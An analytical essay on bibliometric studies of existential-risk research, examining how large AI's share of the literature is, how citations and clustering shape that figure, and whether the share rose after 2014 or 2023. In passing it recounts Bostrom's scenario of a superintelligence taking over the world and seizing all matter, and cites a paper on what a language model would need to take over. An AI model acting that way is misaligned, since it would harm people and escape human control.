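Any search for "existential risk" misses two large bodies of work: research on older hazards by communities that existed before the term, and technical research on making AI safe. Leaving out the first overstates AI's share of the literature, and leaving out the second understates it.

Research on nuclear war is the clearest example of older work. In 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote a report at Los Alamos on whether nuclear bombs could ignite the atmosphere. Shackelford and colleagues cite it as some of the earliest research on existential risk, but it appeared 56 years before Bostrom's paper introduced the term. Later work on nuclear winter concerns another way a war could threaten most of humanity, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail and people starve. Scientists can study each of these steps as a separate subject.

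Research on natural hazards has a similar history. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes half a century of growing scientific awareness of meteor impacts and other natural causes of mass extinction, and also mentions accumulating evidence on the dangers of climate change and unsustainable resource use. Much of that work comes from astronomy, geology, climate science and ecology, and researchers in those fields had no particular reason to adopt a term from philosophy.

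Some environmental researchers have their own terms for global dangers. Jehn and colleagues mention tipping points, critical transitions, systemic risk and polycrisis as overlapping approaches to global risk. Another is planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth's natural systems, such as its climate. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* treats work on planetary boundaries as a separate field of risk research that has much in common with research on global catastrophic risk. A paper on crossing a planetary boundary could be highly relevant to ecosystem collapse and still be missing from the survey.

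Nobody seems to have counted this older literature by a consistent rule. The Global Challenges Bibliography described research on some hazards, such as climate change, as "too voluminous to catalogue", which is one reason CSER limited TERRA to publications on existential risk in general. The centre planned separate bibliographies for individual hazards, including AI and asteroids, but its website still lists them as forthcoming.

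Anyone counting would also have to decide which climate papers are about catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues found two definitions in their climate cluster. Xu and Ramanathan (2017) call warming of more than 3°C catastrophic and more than 5°C beyond catastrophic. Huggel and colleagues (2022) define an existential risk as one that threatens the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community, a nation or humanity. The second definition would include a study of one village losing its land to the sea. The two definitions would produce very different totals, and so very different shares for AI.

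The omission on the AI side is easier to overlook because AI already has the largest cluster in the survey. Critch and Krueger (2020), in an overview within that cluster, summarise possible ways to reduce the danger, including making AI systems more transparent, proving mathematically that they behave as intended, teaching them what people prefer, and designing them to accept correction. Researchers can work on any of these for ordinary engineering reasons, and even those who worry about extinction may leave the word out of a technical paper.

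Much of the discussion also takes place outside journals. Jan Kirchner and colleagues made an early attempt to map it in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), which gathered forum posts as well as papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They noted that researchers shared ideas across several media to move quickly, which made the field hard for newcomers to follow. Scopus is a poor source for such work because it consists mainly of journal articles. Shackelford and colleagues note that it also lacks many books on existential risk, so the gap extends beyond AI.

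### Adding the missing papers

A simple calculation shows how much these omissions could matter. A quarter of the survey's 1,105 documents is about 276 on AI. If someone adds *s* papers on AI safety and *h* papers on other hazards, AI's share becomes

(276 + *s*) / (1,105 + *s* + *h*).

Researchers found 2,328 papers on AI safety in machine-learning conference proceedings, and this count can serve as a value for *s*. No comparable figure exists for *h*, so the table uses an invented figure of 2,000 nuclear and climate papers. The calculation is illustrative and assumes that none of the added papers are already in the survey.

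| Literature counted | AI documents | All documents | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey alone | 276 | 1,105 | 25% |
| Survey plus 2,000 nuclear and climate papers | 276 | 3,105 | 9% |
| Survey plus 2,328 AI safety papers | 2,604 | 3,433 | 76% |
| Survey plus both | 2,604 | 5,433 | 48% |

Assuming no overlap between the survey and the added papers makes little difference. Even if all 276 AI documents in the survey were among the 2,328 conference papers, AI's share would fall only from 76% to 74%. If all 829 other documents in the survey were among the 2,000 nuclear and climate papers, AI's share would rise from 9% to 12%.

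The size of the added literatures matters much more. With the conference papers included, it would take about 7,000 papers on other hazards to bring AI's share back down to a quarter. Whether that many exist depends on what counts as a paper about catastrophe. There are far more than 7,000 if every paper on climate change counts, but there may be fewer if a paper has to discuss the death of a large part of humanity.

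The conference papers raise the same difficulty. CSER's rules require an explicit discussion of catastrophe, which many papers on AI safety lack. A method for making image-recognition software more reliable might eventually help prevent a disaster, but so might research on the geology of old asteroid craters, which TERRA excludes. If only a tenth of the 2,328 papers met this requirement, and nobody added papers on other hazards, AI's share would be 38%.

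The 9% and 76% figures therefore come from inconsistent rules, each of which adds loosely related work to only one side. The 48% in the last row comes from a more even-handed rule, but half of its inputs are invented, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate either.

### Choosing a boundary

The survey's boundary suits the argument about founders and donors, because Cremer and Kemp's criticism concerns a particular community and how it chooses its subjects. People in that community generally use its vocabulary, so a search for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" finds much of what they publish. All of climate science and most engineers who work on reliable software are irrelevant to this argument. The search mainly misses the community's informal writing, which would probably push AI's share above a quarter if it were counted.

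TERRA's boundary is better for finding out which catastrophes scholars study, whatever terms they use. Its rules are the same for every hazard, and its readers can include a paper on nuclear famine that never mentions existential risk. But the search still depends on phrases, so it misses papers that neither use nor cite any of them. A fair count would need a separate search for each hazard and the same test of relevance for all the results.

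A donor deciding what to fund next needs to count the widest literature, because the amount of work already under way matters more than who is doing it. Jehn and colleagues found almost as many papers on climate change as on AI within existential-risk scholarship, but climate change is less neglected because it also has an enormous literature outside the field. Defenders of the field can reasonably argue that a small field should concentrate on subjects that others leave alone.

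That argument has two weaknesses. Most climate research is not about global catastrophe, so the relevant outside work may be much smaller than the literature as a whole suggests. AI safety also has a substantial outside literature now. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy called it highly neglected when they took up the cause, but that description is harder to defend given 2,328 conference papers, even if only some of them deal with catastrophic risks.

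## What do citations add to the count of papers?

A count of papers gives an obscure article the same weight as a book that everyone in the field has read. It could therefore miss the influence of a few works on AI that shape how researchers think, even if most papers are about something else. Suppose 25 of 100 papers are about AI, but 80 of the 100 cite the same book on AI. AI's share of the count is 25%, but the book may have influenced most of the papers.

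A referee for Jehn and colleagues made a similar point. The draft ranked authors by how much they had published. The referee thought it more relevant to know which writings had the most influence, and suggested candidates including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carl Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter.

### The most cited works

In the published survey, Jehn and colleagues warn that researchers have no agreed measure of impact. They used citation counts and OpenAlex's relevance score, which depends on how well a document matches the search terms and also favours highly cited documents. The two measures therefore overlap. On both, three works are the most prominent:

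- Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term "existential risk"
- *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković
- Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

On this basis, they call Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković the most impactful researchers in the field to date. They add that *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of the three works, but give no figures in the text.

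The AcademicInfluence profile *Nick Bostrom* has citation counts for all of these except Ord's book. It is undated, but the newest works it lists are from 2022, so the counts are probably from about then. The last column below is based on that assumption.

| Work | Main subject | Citations | Citations per year to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | AI | 611 | 76 |
| *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) | AI | 408 | 45 |
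| *Existential Risks* (2002) | Existential risk in general | 351 | 18 |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Many hazards | 346 | 25 |
| *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) | Existential risk in general | 323 | 36 |

*Superintelligence* has 1.7 times as many citations as the 2002 paper, and more than four times as many per year. The 2002 paper has had longer to collect citations, which favours it in the total. The yearly rate favours *Superintelligence*, because researchers now publish far more papers that could cite it.

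These figures are only good enough for rough comparisons. The profile lists an article on fracture fluid damage as Bostrom's, and it has two entries for his paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, with 397 and 244 citations. *Superintelligence* probably does have the most citations, but the difference between 351 and 346 is too small to matter.

### How much the most cited works discuss AI

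None of the three most prominent works is in the survey's AI cluster. The algorithm put Bostrom's 2002 paper in the foundations cluster, the 2008 book in governance and *The Precipice* in food security. A count of the AI cluster therefore does not measure what readers of these works learn about AI.

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains very little about AI. The main passage is one short paragraph, in which he imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem. The system turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Elsewhere, he writes one sentence about a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over the world, and briefly considers a small group that uses the first superintelligence to impose its own values.

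Nanotechnology gets much more space. It has two entries in the list of possible causes of extinction and is the main example in a discussion of when countries might use force to stop a dangerous technology. Bostrom even recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help reduce other risks, for example by shortening the period in which people could build destructive nanotechnology but not yet defend against it.

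Researchers can therefore cite the paper for its definition without sharing any worry about AI. But the paper may have steered the field away from nuclear war. Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk of nuclear war was already a recognised priority, and that he had nothing to add to the vast literature on it. If later researchers took the same view, they would have left nuclear war to others, which would help explain why it has no cluster in the survey.

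AI is also a small part of the 2008 book, but *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* give it much more prominence. This order fits the referee's view that the focus on AI came later. It would also fit if Bostrom's interests changed and other people followed him, and four works are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The list does support the critics on one point: a very small circle wrote the books and papers that the field cites most, which a count of 1,105 documents would not show. Bostrom wrote or co-edited three of the four works, and Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile based on OpenAlex data, names both Ord and Ćirković among his co-authors.

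### Which clusters share references

Jehn and colleagues also measured how much the clusters' reference lists overlap. They added up the weighted links between papers in each pair of clusters, using the bibliographic coupling that produced the clusters. The largest overlaps are between foundations and climate change and between foundations and AI.

The food-security cluster also shares many references with foundations, because work in foundations directly inspired it. The other small clusters overlap most with clusters other than foundations. Every cluster shares some references with every other, though sometimes very few. The climate-change cluster's shared references are spread most evenly across the other clusters, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that climate research links ideas about global catastrophe to more general research on risk.

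This pattern is some evidence of a shared canon, a set of works that researchers on different hazards all cite. Jehn and colleagues think most clusters refer back to the foundational works, probably for their definitions. But a large overlap could also come from many little-known references. Suppose *a* papers in one cluster and *b* papers in another cite the same work, and *n* papers in the whole dataset cite it. The work creates *ab* links between the clusters, each with a weight of 1/*n*, so it adds

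*ab*/*n*

to their overlap. If 60 foundations papers and 40 AI papers cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, and nobody else does, it adds 60 × 40/100 = 24. An obscure article cited by two papers in each cluster, and by no others, adds 2 × 2/4 = 1. Twenty-four obscure articles would therefore add as much as one famous paper.

Larger clusters also tend to have larger overlaps, because they contain more papers that could share a reference. If the AI cluster had four times as many papers as the pandemics cluster, and the average link to a foundations paper were equally strong for both, AI's total overlap with foundations would be four times as large. AI and climate change have the most papers of any hazards, so they would probably have the largest overlaps with foundations even if their papers were no more strongly linked to it than papers on other hazards. Dividing each total by the number of possible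 pairs of papers would correct for cluster size.

Jehn and colleagues say the strong overlaps with foundations arose because early scholars were particularly interested in AI and so cited and explored it in their foundational works. This is plausible for AI, but it doesn't explain why foundations overlaps so much with climate change. Taking the AI overlap as proof that worries about AI created the canon would mean saying the same about worries over the climate.

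Shared references also don't show which field influenced the other. The overlap would look the same whether early authors drew on AI research when they defined existential risk or AI researchers adopted the definitions years later. A better test would be to count how many of the references in foundations papers published before 2010 are about AI. The survey's published data would make this fairly easy.

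### Cited authors and prolific authors

The authors who publish the most are mostly not the most influential. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have the most documents in the survey, and many of the others near the top work on food security. The main exception is Ćirković, who is among both the most prolific and the most influential authors. He has published in the AI cluster too, but his 2015 paper there is one of the sceptical ones.

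The Rankless profiles of Bostrom (2025), Seth D. Baum (2026) and Toby Ord (2025) show how different these careers are. The table's figures come from these profiles and use "indexed" citations, meaning those from papers that have themselves been cited.

| Author | Papers | Indexed citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 47 | about 3,100 | 66 |
| Baum | 83 | about 1,500 | 18 |
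| Ord | 18 | 380 | 21 |

Baum has written almost twice as many papers as Bostrom but has about half as many citations. Denkenberger works mostly on hazards other than AI, though he and Turchin have classified AI risks. With other co-authors, he has compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce after a catastrophe and considered how to prevent a supervolcano from erupting.

Baum's work, by contrast, has shifted towards AI. *Publications* lists 29 of his research publications from 2011 to 2016, and only one is clearly about AI, going by titles and descriptions. Of the 49 from 2017 onwards, about 25 are. Many of these concern ethics or governance, such as how to certify AI systems and whether AI ethics should consider nonhumans, but some are directly about catastrophe. A 2025 paper, for instance, compares the characteristics of large language models with those an AI system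 might need to take over the world. In *Bio*, Baum singles out AI and nuclear war among the global risks he has studied using quantitative methods.

Rankless puts 18 of Baum's 83 papers (22%) under the ethics and social impacts of AI, compared with about a third of the publications since 2011 on his own list. Its subject labels are not very reliable. For example, it puts 22 of Bostrom's 47 papers under space science and extraterrestrial life, and doesn't list AI among his recurring topics.

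The ranking of prolific authors is also a poor measure of how much the field works on AI. In the foundations and food-security clusters, a small group writes most of the papers, so each member has a high total. Authorship in the AI cluster is less concentrated. AI can therefore be the largest subject even though few of the most prolific authors specialise in it.

### Why citation counts are a rough guide

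Citations to books are particularly hard to count, and three of the four most prominent works are books. Databases may list different editions separately, or record a citation to one chapter without adding it to the book's total. For example, the survey lists an essay on biases that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks* separately from the book, in a different cluster.

Ord's *The Precipice* is one of the three most prominent works in the survey, but Rankless lists only 380 indexed citations for everything he has written and does not include existential risk among his recurring topics. The site probably misses much or all of the book's impact, even though it uses the same underlying database as the survey.

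Citation totals also depend on the counting rules. Baum has about 2,500 citations on Rankless, but about 1,500 under its stricter rule. The ten most cited works on Bostrom's AcademicInfluence profile have 4,027 citations in total, more than all 47 of his papers have on Rankless. Comparing one author's total from one site with another author's total from the other would therefore be meaningless.

An author's total also mixes different subjects. Of those 4,027 citations to Bostrom, about a quarter are to works on AI and another quarter to works on existential or global catastrophic risk. The other half are to his work on human enhancement, transhumanism, the simulation argument and related problems in probability, and would alone make him a highly cited philosopher.

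Many citations to *Superintelligence* probably come from outside existential-risk research. If all 611 came from the survey's 1,105 documents, more than half of them would have to cite the book, even though some were published before it. Researchers in computer science, law or business can cite it as a well-known book about AI without contributing to the study of catastrophe. Its lead over the 2002 paper therefore shows that it reached more scholars, but not that it had more influence within the field.

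It would be more informative to count, cluster by cluster, how many of the 1,105 documents cite each work. If most papers on food security and pandemics cited *Superintelligence*, critics would have good evidence that concern about AI had spread into research on other hazards. Their case would be much weaker if those papers cited only the 2002 definition.

Even that count would not separate agreement from criticism. Goertzel's 2015 critique of Bostrom would count as much as an article that accepts Bostrom's argument. *The Precipice* also receives critical citations. Jehn and colleagues call it one of the clearest examples of assessing each hazard separately. Other researchers consider that approach too simple because it neglects how exposed and vulnerable societies are.

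A critical citation can still be evidence of influence. Scholars who write articles against *Superintelligence* take their subject from the book, even if they reject its conclusions. Citation counts are therefore better evidence about which works shaped the debate than about which ones persuaded people.

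## Did AI's share rise after 2014?

AI's share of existential-risk research probably did not jump after 2014. Jehn and colleagues found that the field's mix of subjects stayed much the same from 2010 to 2023, while yearly output grew about fifteenfold. A moderate rise is still possible, because the field published so little before 2014 that AI's earlier share is very uncertain.

### Why 2014?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and brought the argument that AI could be dangerous to a much wider audience. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk the same year, and Open Philanthropy made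 AI safety a priority in 2016.

None of this could have affected publications immediately. Someone who read the book in 2014 might have published a paper on it a year or two later. A grant takes longer, because the recipient often has to hire people before starting work. If the book and the money changed the field, most of the effect should appear from about 2016.

If AI's share rose after 2014, its percentage would be higher in most years after 2014 than in most years before, by more than its usual yearly variation, and it would stay higher. If the share was already climbing before 2014, it would have to climb faster afterwards.

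AI's share can also rise because researchers publish less on other subjects. If a field publishes 20 papers on AI and 80 on everything else, AI's share is 20%. If the other papers drop to 60 and the number on AI stays the same, AI's share rises to 25%. Comparing AI with one other subject, such as climate change, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, may have increased interest in climate research at about the same time.

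### The yearly series

As well as counting documents per year, Jehn and colleagues charted each cluster's percentage of the year's output. They write that the proportions have "stayed fairly similar" since 2010, with somewhat more variety of topics in the last few years. The main changes they mention do not involve AI:

- Governance steadily lost ground.
- Global resilience and food security began as a cluster in 2015.
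- Pandemics rose in 2020.

AI is the largest subject in the dataset, so a doubling of its share after 2014 would have been a bigger change than the arrival of the food-security papers. The study would almost certainly have mentioned it.

The article describes the chart in words but gives no percentage for AI in any single year and no averages for the years before and after 2014. It comes closest when it states that AI is "usually around a quarter" of each year's publications, which leaves room for a moderate rise. For example, averages of 20% before 2014 and 28% afterwards would arguably both count as "around a quarter". In a year with 150 documents, that difference amounts to 12 documents.

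AI's average share over the whole period doesn't show whether its share rose after 2014, because most of the documents date from the later years. If output grew by the same percentage each year, from 10 documents in 2010 to 150 in 2023, the field published about 80 documents from 2010 to 2014 and about 675 from 2015 to 2023. AI could then have made up 15% of the documents in the first period and 26% in the second, and its overall share would still be about 25%.

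Jehn and colleagues found, however, that the Foundations and Governance clusters were more dominant from 2000 to 2010, and that research has since spread more evenly. They say the literature began with a narrow set of philosophical discussions and slowly branched out into more specific topics. AI's share was therefore probably smaller in the 2000s than it is now. But if most of the increase came around 2010, *Superintelligence* and the money that followed it can't have caused it.

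### How the other changes affect AI's share

Shares add up to 100%, so when Governance's share fell, the combined share of the other subjects rose. The number of governance papers could still have grown. For example, a drop from 20% of 10 documents a year to 5% of 150 would be an increase from two papers to seven or eight.

The food-security papers had the opposite effect. If they took 10% of the field's output and every older subject lost ground in proportion, AI's share would have dropped from 25% to 22.5%. If AI stayed at 25%, it made up 28% of the papers outside food security and so gained on the older subjects. A flat share can therefore hide some growth in AI relative to older subjects when the field keeps adding topics. The effect is small, though, and the decline of Governance works against it.

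The pandemic makes 2020 hard to compare with other years. Total output on existential risk fell that year, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Pandemics was the only cluster that grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers who normally studied other catastrophes switched to COVID-19, in their papers or in work outside academia. They cite a similar pattern in the life sciences, where papers on COVID-19 rose rapidly in 2020 and papers on all other topics declined.

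AI's share could have risen or fallen in 2020. Suppose the field published 100 documents in 2019, with 25 on AI and five on pandemics, and 90 in 2020, with 15 on pandemics. If the number on AI fell by the same proportion as the number on other non-pandemic subjects, AI's share would have dropped from 25% to 22%. If the number on AI held steady, its share would have risen to 28%. Anyone comparing the years before and after 2014 should check whether the result changes without 2020.

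The clustering may also understate AI's share in the early years. The algorithm groups papers by shared references, which works best when there is a specialist literature to cite. A 2008 paper on AI risk had few earlier works on the subject to cite and may have cited mostly general works on existential risk, so the algorithm could have put it in Foundations. By 2020, a similar paper could cite dozens of works on AI and would probably have ended up in the AI cluster. This would make AI's share appear to rise even if researchers' interest in it had not changed. Sorting the early papers by hand would show how many AI papers were misplaced.

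### How much the early years can show

Even if a field always devotes a quarter of its effort to AI, the share of its papers about AI will vary from year to year, because some papers take longer to get through peer review and some authors have busy years. The share varies much more when the field publishes few papers.

Let *p* be the underlying share of AI papers and *n* the number of documents in a year. If each document is independently about AI with probability *p*, the observed share will fall within

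*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

in about 95% of years. For *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 10, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1875/10) = 0.27, or 27 percentage points. For *n* = 150, it is 7 points.

| Documents in the year | Margin in percentage points | Range of observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 0% to 52% |
| 25 | 17 | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 12 | 13% to 37% |
| 100 | 8 | 17% to 33% |
| 150 | 7 | 18% to 32% |

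The formula is only approximate for very small totals, and for 10 documents it gives a lower limit slightly below zero. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. With 10 documents and an underlying share of 25%, there is a 6% chance that none is about AI and an 8% chance that at least half are. A chart of the years around 2010 could therefore show AI's share at zero one year and at half or more the next, even if researchers' interests had not changed.

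Combining several years helps. For two periods with *n*₁ and *n*₂ documents and the same underlying share, the margin for the difference between the observed shares is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

With 80 documents up to the end of 2014 and 675 afterwards, the margin of error on the change in AI's share is about 10 percentage points. A rise from 20% to 25% could therefore easily be due to chance, though a rise from 12.5% to 25% would usually be detectable. New papers would barely reduce the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 80 early documents.

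Moving the boundary to the end of 2016, to allow for publication delays, would put about 140 documents in the earlier period and reduce the margin to 8 points. But anyone who tries several boundaries and reports the one with the largest difference is likely to find a turning point by chance. Choosing the year in advance, based on how long papers and grants usually take, would be better.

These margins are probably too narrow, because papers aren't independent. One author may write three papers on the same idea, and a journal's special issue on AI can add several at once. If papers effectively came in pairs on the same subject, the margin would grow from 27 to 38 points for a year with 10 documents, and from 7 to 10 points for a year with 150.

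Jehn and colleagues counted every document their method found, so there is no sampling error in AI's share of those documents. But the claim about 2014 is that researchers' priorities changed, and the yearly figures are still noisy evidence for that.

### Has the attention to AI "intensified"?

Jehn and colleagues write in their discussion that much of the early work under the name "existential risk" gave major attention to AI, and that this "has intensified over time". However, they describe stable proportions in their results. There are several ways both statements could be true.

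The simplest explanation is that the two statements are about different periods. The proportions have been stable since 2010, whereas the "early work" in the discussion presumably includes the 2000s, when Foundations and Governance made up more of the field. Attention to AI could have grown until about 2010 and then kept pace with everything else. This explanation fits the text best, and it doesn't support 2014 as a turning point.

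They may instead have meant the number of AI papers, which would have grown about fifteenfold even if AI's share had stayed constant. Such growth would not show that the field had turned towards AI.

Discussion of AI may also have grown within the other clusters, essentially all of which discuss it to some extent. If, for example, the AI cluster stayed at 25% of the field while the proportion of other papers that discuss AI rose from 10% to 30%, the share of all papers that discuss AI would grow from 32.5% to 47.5%, but a chart of the clusters would show no change. Nobody seems to have published this share by year. Searching the titles and abstracts of the other nine clusters for AI terms would be a quick way to calculate it.

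The growth may also have happened outside the dataset. According to Jehn and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the AI research they collected had appeared in traditional academic outlets. This seriously limits any test of the effect of money. If the donors who took up AI safety after 2014 paid mainly for technical research, which often doesn't mention existential risk, the survey would miss many of the papers they funded.

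"Attention" could also mean funding. A commenter on a July 2025 Effective Altruism Forum summary of Jehn and colleagues' paper complained that a large part of the money for catastrophic-risk research now goes to AI, which has left organisations working on other hazards without funds. ALLFED, for instance, was cutting many of its programmes. The commenter called the paper "a bit like a requiem to the field". Funding can shift several years before publications do, so this is compatible with a flat share up to 2023. But the comment describes the mid-2020s and offers little evidence about what happened after 2014.

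The phrase about intensifying attention may simply be a concession to a referee. Jehn and colleagues added it when they revised the paper, after the referee had argued that the focus on AI came later than they claimed. They kept their description of stable proportions and didn't add a count to support the new phrase. If the phrase is a concession, the yearly series is the better evidence.

Researchers can change topics without changing the field's proportions, because shifts in different directions can cancel each other out. Baum, for example, wrote almost nothing on AI from 2011 to 2016, but about half of Baum's publications since then are on the subject. People who point to 2014 have this kind of shift in mind. At about the same time, other researchers were starting to write about food security.

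### The dispute with the referee

Jehn and colleagues had said that AI is prominent because the field began with a focus on it. The referee objected that the field's founding texts, which predate the period discussed here, are mostly about other dangers.

The disagreement is limited. In the public review of Jehn and colleagues' paper, the same referee accepted that the modern field, as Bostrom conceived it, arose partly from concerns about AI. The referee's main point was that the field's history goes back further and has more to do with nuclear weapons. The referee also thought the present focus on AI was very unlikely to change, particularly given recent progress in AI.

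The authors made several changes:

- They added a history of earlier concern about global catastrophe, including the atomic scientists' warnings, Bertrand Russell and the anti-nuclear movement, and Isaac Asimov's book *A Choice of Catastrophes*.
- They replaced the sentence about the field's starting point with the more cautious claim about "early work".
- They stopped naming Bostrom and Baum as examples of early scholars who considered AI a serious threat, and referred instead to "many of the early scholars".
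- They renamed the section that discusses AI's prominence from "More balanced topic selection" to "More research on a wider range of topics".

Removing Baum's name was sensible because so little of Baum's early work was about AI. The new section title is also easier to defend, since "more balanced" implies that a quarter is too much, which a count of papers cannot show.

In the July 2025 summary, Jehn and colleagues still attribute AI's dominance both to the field's origins and to current concerns about rapid technological progress.

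The draft also seemed to conflict with its own results. If the field had focused on AI from the start, the AI cluster should have been large in the 2000s. Jehn and colleagues found that Foundations and Governance were more dominant in that decade, which supports the referee's view. They can answer that early authors discussed AI within general papers on existential risk, which the algorithm would have put in Foundations. The large overlap in references between Foundations and AI is consistent with this, but it doesn't show when those references appeared.

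The referee and the authors could both be right. Bostrom and others may have been worried about AI from the start but written mainly about definitions and other hazards because there was little research on AI risk to discuss. Their papers would then fit the referee's description, and the founders' interests would still have shaped what came later, as the authors claim.

Jehn and colleagues suggest a reason for AI's prominence other than the founders' interests, which is that hazards scholars have discussed widely only in the last two decades, such as AI, are more likely to be connected with existential-risk research. People who worried about advanced AI in 2005 had hardly any established field of their own, unlike nuclear researchers, so existential-risk research was an obvious place for their work. If this is right, AI would have had a large share from early on, even without *Superintelligence*,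 and its share might fall as AI safety develops its own conferences and terms.

There are too few early papers to resolve the dispute with statistics. If the field published 40 documents between 2002 and 2009, the margin of error around a share of 25% would be 13 percentage points. But someone could read all 40 and record how many pages of each cover AI, nuclear war and natural hazards, which would test the claim that early researchers gave AI major attention. To find out why they chose those subjects, a historian would need letters, grant applications and interviews.

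## What changed after 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI system. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

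If these events changed what existential-risk researchers study, the change should appear in papers from about 2024 onwards, because researchers had probably written many of the 2023 papers before the pause letter came out. The yearly series from Jehn and colleagues ends in 2023, when each hazard's share of the papers was about the same as in earlier years. Nobody seems to have sorted later papers by hazard, either by updating that survey or by making a comparable count from OpenAlex or Scopus.

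A new count would measure any change after 2023 more precisely than the existing count measures the change around 2014, because the field now publishes more. At about 150 documents a year, 2024 and 2025 would add 300. Comparing these with the roughly 675 documents from 2015 to 2023 would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on any change in AI's share, versus 10 points for the change around 2014. That would usually be enough to detect a rise from 25% to 35%.

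Jehn and colleagues published their exact query and their code, so repeating the search would be easy. Adding two years to the old chart would be harder, because it would mean clustering the documents from every year again. With fractional counting, new documents change the links among old ones, so an article from 2015 could move to a different cluster.

The vocabulary may have changed too. "Existential risk" is now a familiar phrase in general writing about AI, so a new search would probably return more AI papers that use the phrase but don't study the risk than the old search did. Unless someone removed those papers, AI's share of the results would rise even if there were no more research on catastrophe.

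### What the newer studies count

Several bibliometric studies do cover the years after 2023, but they all start from AI.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025 with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They kept what they describe as the 608 most cited, of which 81.58% appeared in 2021 or later.

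Choosing papers by citations should work against recent ones, which have had little time to collect any. The effect was probably small here, because the 608 publications include an erratum and 15 conference reviews. People hardly ever cite these, so the selection can't have removed much.

Bernardelli and Giudici (2025), in *AI Risk Management*, also used Scopus, but searched titles and keywords for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk". They found 129 documents. The yearly figures from the two studies show a similar jump:

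| Year | AI safety (Azmi and colleagues) | AI risk (Bernardelli and Giudici) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 45 | 9 |
| 2023 | 86 | 27 |
| 2024 | 198 | 53 |

The rapid growth seems to have started later than 2020, the year Azmi and colleagues give. In their own data, output was nearly flat until 2022, with 38 publications from 2020 and 47 from 2021, and then roughly doubled in each of the next two years. Another 120 appeared in the first half of 2025. This is good evidence that research on AI safety sped up at about the time ChatGPT spread.

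Most of this research isn't about existential risk, though. Common keywords in the AI safety study include reinforcement learning, deep learning and adversarial machine learning, which concerns inputs designed to fool a system. "Existential risk" is one of several themes on the study's keyword map, where it is closely linked to "superintelligence" and "value alignment".

Bernardelli and Giudici's review, in the journal *Risks*, has an even wider scope. It covers model failures, discrimination, cyberattacks, job losses and misinformation as well as existential threats, and is meant to help develop ways of managing AI risks. Of the eight highly cited papers it summarises, only one, by Sotala and Yampolskiy, is mainly about global catastrophe from advanced AI. The search was limited to subjects such as computer science, engineering, social sciences and business, and left out arts and humanities,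 so it probably missed much of the philosophical work on extinction.

In a third project, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected frameworks that classify the risks from AI and combined them into a database of 1,725 entries. Their searches returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these with software that learns from a reader's decisions and predicts when further reading is unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added another 31 that experts recommended between May 2024 and December 2025.

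Of the resulting 74 documents, all but five (93%) date from after 2020. People who recommend documents to a living database tend to suggest new ones, which could have inflated this figure, but not by much. Even if all five older documents were among the original 43, 88% of that group would still date from after 2020.

The repository therefore shows that most attempts to classify AI risks are recent. It doesn't show how many researchers study those risks, because a single framework may summarise hundreds of papers or none. The 93% figure covers 2021 and 2022 as well as the years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the change came in 2023. Preprints and reports make up 41 of the repository's 74 documents, and Scopus, which consists mainly of journals and conference papers, would miss most of them.

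### The largest count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has counted far more publications than any of these studies. Its staff trained a machine-learning model to find articles on AI safety among hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the staff wrote their own definition because no authoritative one existed. The definition is very broad, covering safety, security and related concerns, and the staff warn that the model sometimes selects irrelevant articles.

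ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, excluding those published only in Chinese. That is about 40 times the 1,105 documents across all hazards that Jehn and colleagues kept after filtering. Output grew by 312% over the period, with an especially large jump in 2023.

Safety was still only about 2% of all AI research, because the rest of the field also grew quickly. ETO's previous figure was also 2%, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

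The latest figures cover 2019 to 2024. The country table in ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 AI safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. On these figures, just under 3% of AI articles are about safety.

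That percentage is a rough calculation from rounded numbers rather than ETO's own estimate. ETO had expanded its classification of research fields before this release, so the apparent rise from 2% may partly reflect the new classification. From 2019 to 2024, the number of AI safety articles rose by 66% in the United States and 365% in China.

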